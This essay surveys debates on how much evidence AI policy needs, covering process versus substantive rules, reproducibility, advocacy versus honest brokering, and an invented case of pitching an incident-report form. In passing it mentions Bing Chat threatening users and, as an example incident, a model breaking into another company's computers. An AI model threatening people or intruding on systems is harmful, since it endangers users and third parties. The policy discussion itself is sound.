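Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that waiting also favours AI companies, because they control much of the evidence. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the decisions that led to it. If governments act only on published evidence, a company has a good reason not to publish evidence of such failures.

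Some evidence is missing even though nobody is hiding it. Researchers can count a chatbot's insults more easily than its subtler stereotypes, and a disaster that hasn't happened leaves no data. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth launch. Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for more evidence with the tobacco debate, in which a doctor told Congress in 1965 to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence".

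For Casper and colleagues, the answer depends on the kind of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their AI systems, and process rules limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require the label sooner, because the label produces information. They list 15 such process measures for AI, including registering models, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. As of February 2025, only the EU had enacted a duty to report incidents, out of the seven jurisdictions they compared. California has since passed one.

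They call the cost of making a company register a harmless model practically negligible. This seems right for a registration form, but it is less convincing for independent risk assessments, which are also on the list and could cost a smaller developer a lot. They reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised similar measures, but that doesn't lower the cost for a company that hasn't.

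### A high bar for drastic rules

One of the main targets of Casper and colleagues is a 2024 web article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors said that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues found the article's proposals too vague to act on and pointed out that five of its authors had undisclosed company ties. Several have since disclosed them.

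The two groups disagree less than this suggests. The sentence about a high standard refers to drastic rules, and Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify postponing such rules. In June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues recommended that California make developers publish their safety practices and report incidents, both of which are on the list of 15. In their California report, they also counted modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence, so officials wouldn't have to wait for someone to be hurt before acting.

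Researchers disagree more about whose judgement to trust. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that AI policy needs agreement among scientists as well as good studies, and that no established process produces it. He wrote this before the UN set up its scientific panel. He wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to run a process like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's, in which scientists discuss a question until they reach reasoned agreement, without voting. If they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to probabilities and publish the dissenting comments.

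Casper and colleagues use the same conference, NeurIPS, as an example of industry influence. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers there in 2023. Bommasani acknowledges the problem but thinks NeurIPS can manage it much as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. The comparison is weak because a reviewer can easily decline a colleague's paper, whereas AI rules would affect companies that employ or fund many attendees. A consensus process could instead bar employees of AI providers from membership, as the EU's scientific panel does.

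### Can officials rely on the papers?

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, think the problem starts with the research. They call a finding reproducible if an independent team reaches it again using its own materials and a different method or dataset. If many published findings fail this test, officials can't tell reliable findings from unreliable ones, and companies can exploit the confusion.

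Suppose, for example, that researchers test 1,000 ideas for making AI models safer, of which 100 work, and journals publish only the apparent successes. Studies with large samples detect 80% of the ideas that work, while studies with small samples detect only 20%. Chance makes 5% of the useless ideas look successful, or 20% if researchers choose their analysis after seeing the data.

| How researchers work | True findings published | False findings published | Share that is true |
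|---|---|---|---|
| Large samples, analysis fixed in advance | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| Small samples, analysis fixed in advance | 20 | 45 | 31% |
| Large samples, analysis chosen afterwards | 80 | 180 | 31% |

An official who believes a typical paper with small samples or a flexible analysis will be wrong roughly two times in three. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams recommend larger samples and preregistration, in which researchers publish their predictions and planned experiments before they start. They also want journals to publish failures, so that an official could see when 20 teams have tried a method and only one has made it work.

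Other fields show that the worry is realistic. When psychologists repeated 100 published studies, only 36% gave a significant result in the same direction. The best-known case in policy is a 2010 economics paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which reported that growth falls once a country's external debt reaches 60% of its annual output. Governments cited it to defend spending cuts, and other researchers later found missing data and calculation errors. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams repeat the argument that euro countries used the paper to support a treaty with a 60% debt limit. The paper can at most have helped to defend that limit, which dates from the Maastricht Treaty of 1992. Better statistics wouldn't have stopped politicians from looking for a study that supported what they already wanted.

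Their evidence about AI is thinner. They have no count of failed replications and instead track how many NeurIPS papers mention GitHub, where researchers share code. They admit that this measure is imperfect.

Better research habits also can't solve the whole problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so independent researchers can't afford to repeat the work. Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025), in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*, add that a study of how people use an AI system can become impossible to repeat once the company updates the system. A process rule could help by requiring companies to keep old versions available to researchers.

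Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams accept that governments must be able to react to AI, and they don't ask officials to act only on findings that a second team has reproduced. That requirement would create the delay that Casper and colleagues warn about. The Mason-Williams standards are most useful when a rule depends on a particular number, such as the score at which a model counts as dangerous.

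These researchers all want better evidence, but they would look for it in different places. To find out whether a model helps beginners make a biological weapon, Casper's group would require the developer to report its internal tests. Bommasani would also ask scientists what they can agree on, and Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams would want a larger, preregistered trial. A government could do all three, but of the three, only a legal duty to report gives it access to evidence the company would prefer to keep private.

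### How much evidence for which measure?

A cheap measure needs less evidence to justify it than an expensive one. Suppose a measure costs C whether or not a danger is real, and prevents harm worth B if it is. The measure is worth adopting when the probability of the danger is greater than C ÷ B. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Measure | Cost (C) | Harm prevented if the danger is real (B) | Worth adopting above |
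|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report incidents | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Licence before release | 30 | 60 | 50% |

An official who puts the chance of danger at 20% should require reports now but hold off on requiring licences. If a year of reports raises that estimate to 60%, licences become worthwhile too.

But if the licence would prevent a catastrophe worth 1,000, it would be worth adopting at any probability above 3%, and the official should introduce both measures at once. People who seem to disagree about how much evidence is enough may therefore disagree about how bad the harm would be, or whether there would still be time to act after its first clear sign.

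*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends a similar approach that it calls adaptive governance, in which institutions act on the best evidence they have, state what is uncertain, watch the results and revise the rules. It also says that speculative claims alone can't justify broad restrictions, though the calculation suggests that whether they can depends on the size of the possible harm.

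When advising, a researcher can state the measure, how confident they are that it would help, and what result would change their mind. For example, "Require incident reports now, and reconsider licences if more than a few involve loss of control" is firm about reporting, which is cheap, without exaggerating what anyone knows about licensing, which is expensive.

### One policy or several options?

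The researcher also has to choose between arguing for one policy, as an issue advocate does, and setting out the options, as an honest broker does. Many scientists fear that advocacy will make the public trust them less. The evidence, mainly from climate science, suggests that the loss of trust is usually small but depends on the policy.

van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, showed 996 Dutch adults a short article by a fictional professor on how replacing garden tiles with plants cools cities. In one version the professor only explained the facts. In the other he also urged readers to remove their tiles and the government to encourage it. Both versions scored between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7 for the professor's credibility. The advocate did slightly better, largely because readers thought he cared more. Advocacy helped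 him less with readers who worried little about climate change, and it didn't make readers in general feel more called to act.

Garden tiles are much less controversial than licences for AI developers. An earlier experiment that van Sebille and colleagues cite suggests that a scientist can lose credibility by arguing for nuclear power. They also cite a survey in which 74% of Americans and 70% of Germans thought climate scientists should advocate specific policies. Scientific American reports that support was lower, at 62% in the United States and 51% in Germany, when the question was about carbon taxes. Activism seems to damage credibility more than written advocacy does. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* found that activism moderately reduced how competent scientists seemed and made them look more hypocritical, though the loss of trust was small.

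None of these studies measured officials' trust, which may work differently. *Identifying Trustworthy Experts* found that health policymakers preferred researchers they had already worked with and relied on colleagues to recommend new ones. Academic credentials were seldom enough, because policymakers also wanted people who understood government. A researcher an office doesn't know will therefore probably gain more from an introduction by a researcher it already trusts than from more publications. Other scientists may also judge an advocate more harshly than officials do. *Advocacy*, based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes the fear of losing the public's trust from the fear that colleagues will doubt one's objectivity.

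Brokering may protect trust, but it can reduce a researcher's effect. Pi and colleagues held a workshop in Britain with 13 specialists, including four from regulators. Participants thought AI safety researchers had influenced governments partly by offering numbers and proposing concrete steps that fitted existing rules. This is only the opinion of a small group, but it is plausible, because a busy official who has to choose among six options may not choose any.

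Many scientists also mix roles. *Of Issue Advocates and Honest Brokers* studied how American and German pandemic scientists saw themselves. It classed 14% as advocates and 12% as honest brokers. Another 29% considered themselves neutral and detached from politics but thought their expertise gave them authority in policy disputes. Scientists in this group could easily push a policy without realising it.

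It makes most sense to set out options when the choice depends on values, or on facts the official knows better, such as what the budget allows, and to argue for one policy when the evidence rules out the alternatives or the official asks for a recommendation. A researcher who switches from one to the other should say so at that moment, for example by saying, "The trial shows that this form works better. I also think you should make it compulsory, because I would rather burden companies than miss an incident." There is some evidence that this helps. According to research that van Sebille and colleagues describe, a persuasive tone reduces trust when the audience doesn't expect it, but not when scientists are open about their motives.

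### Advice that rests on little evidence

Plenty of people offer researchers more general advice on influencing policy, but hardly any of them have tested it. Oliver and Cairney (2019), in *The dos and don’ts of influencing policy*, found 86 publications with such advice and condensed it into eight tips:

- Do high-quality research.
- Make it relevant and readable.
- Understand how policy is made.
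- Be accessible to policymakers.
- Decide whether to be an advocate or a broker.
- Build relationships, with ground rules.
- Be entrepreneurial, or find someone who is.
- Keep asking whether to engage and whether it is working.

Oliver and Cairney found few evaluations of whether any strategy increases a researcher's influence. Most of the publications they reviewed were blogs, letters and editorials. These often cited each other, sometimes with identical phrases, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

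The tips also hide contradictions. Writers disagree about whether researchers should make simple, definite statements or convey complexity. They also disagree about whether academics should push for policies, which some warn destroys their independence. The companion article *How should academics engage in policymaking to achieve impact?* (Cairney and Oliver, 2018) explains that the advice is consistent largely because it is vague, safe and focused on individuals.

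Much of this advice also comes from people who think they have succeeded. Suppose 1,000 researchers spend years getting to know officials, and 20 of them see a policy change. All 20 can truthfully write that they built relationships first, but the other 980 are unlikely to write about their experience. The published advice would look the same even if the relationships had made no difference.

In a summary for UPEN, the British universities' policy engagement network, the two add that most of the advice comes from high-status white men in rich countries, who have good access and support. A junior researcher on a short contract may be unable to spend years attending unpaid meetings. The review also finds that women and people of colour may face more abuse. Even senior experts can be penalised for speaking out. David Nutt lost his role as a British government adviser after publicly criticising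 the government's drug policy.

Oliver and Cairney conclude that serious engagement is more like a career choice than an event, and may take years to have an effect or never have one. Researchers can still use the tips as a list of things to consider, but they should rely more on the few experiments for predictions. The study of American cities, for example, suggests asking whether a proposal would change a job that somebody already has.

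### An invented example: reporting AI incidents

The following researcher and her trial are invented, but the institutions are real. She has designed a form for AI companies to report incidents, such as a model breaking into another company's computers. A company reporting an incident answers five questions within 48 hours and sends a full report within 30 days.

In her preregistered trial, 200 employees of AI companies each described a fictional incident, 100 on a blank page and 100 on her form. Assessors judged the severity correctly from 60 of the blank-page reports and 80 of the forms, a difference of 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 32). She can therefore say firmly that the form makes reports easier to assess. The trial doesn't show that companies will admit real incidents when they might be fined, or that reporting prevents harm.

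She considers three places to take it: the US testing centre (CAISSI, formerly CAISI), the UK Parliament and the EU's AI Office.

| Question | US testing centre | UK Parliament | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can decide? | The centre can recommend the form, but Congress would have to create a general duty to use it | A majority of members, which in practice usually means ministers | The office, within the limits of the AI Act |
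| When? | While Congress is still working on the SAFE AI Act | While members can still amend the cybersecurity bill | Now, because the reporting duty already exists |
| What do they lack? | Legal power and a permanent head | Time, technical staff and a drafted clause | Staff, and perhaps a quick way to sort reports |
| What must stay public? | The form and all the trial results | Her evidence and any work with a campaign | The form, the results and who paid for the trial |
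| What would make her stop? | A condition that she can't publish | Supporters who keep claiming that the trial proves the form prevents disasters | A request to endorse a form that the office won't let her criticise |

She writes two pages for the US centre and asks its technical staff for a call. The centre's open consultation is about measuring uplift, so she doesn't submit a comment on incidents there. She turns down a secondment for now, since the White House stopped the centre publishing its test results and could do the same to hers. She sends the same two pages to Democratic and Republican staff working on the SAFE AI Act. The bill's outline already includes incident reports, so she doesn't need to argue for a duty to report. Instead she acts as a broker and sets out who could receive the reports, how quickly, and the drawbacks of each choice. If an agency later proposes a rule, she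 can submit a formal comment that the agency has to consider.

In Britain, a new duty needs legislation, and a busy MP given only a list of options would still have to write the clause. The researcher therefore becomes an advocate and says so. She offers a draft amendment to members of several parties and sends the trial results to a select committee to put them on the public record. ControlAI could introduce her to many supporters, but members who oppose its proposed ban might then reject the form too, so she decides to brief members independently. Because the amendment will probably fail unless ministers adopt the idea, she also sends it to the department responsible for the bill.

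The AI Office already has the power the researcher needs, like the American cities that already sent a letter each year and only had to change the wording. She asks for an hour with the staff who handle incident reports and first asks them what slows them down. She then offers two versions of the incident report form, a short one that is quicker to complete and a longer one that captures more detail. She doesn't recommend either, because the staff know better how many reports they can read.

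Her one firm recommendation is that the office alternate the two versions for a year and publish how well each works. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged it too early to assess in detail how the new reporting rules in Europe and California would affect risks. Real reports would provide some of the evidence her trial couldn't.

If she has time for only one of the three, she should start with the AI Office. It may already have settled on a form, but she can find that out with one email. Results from real incidents would also give her a much stronger case in Washington and London than another trial with fictional ones.
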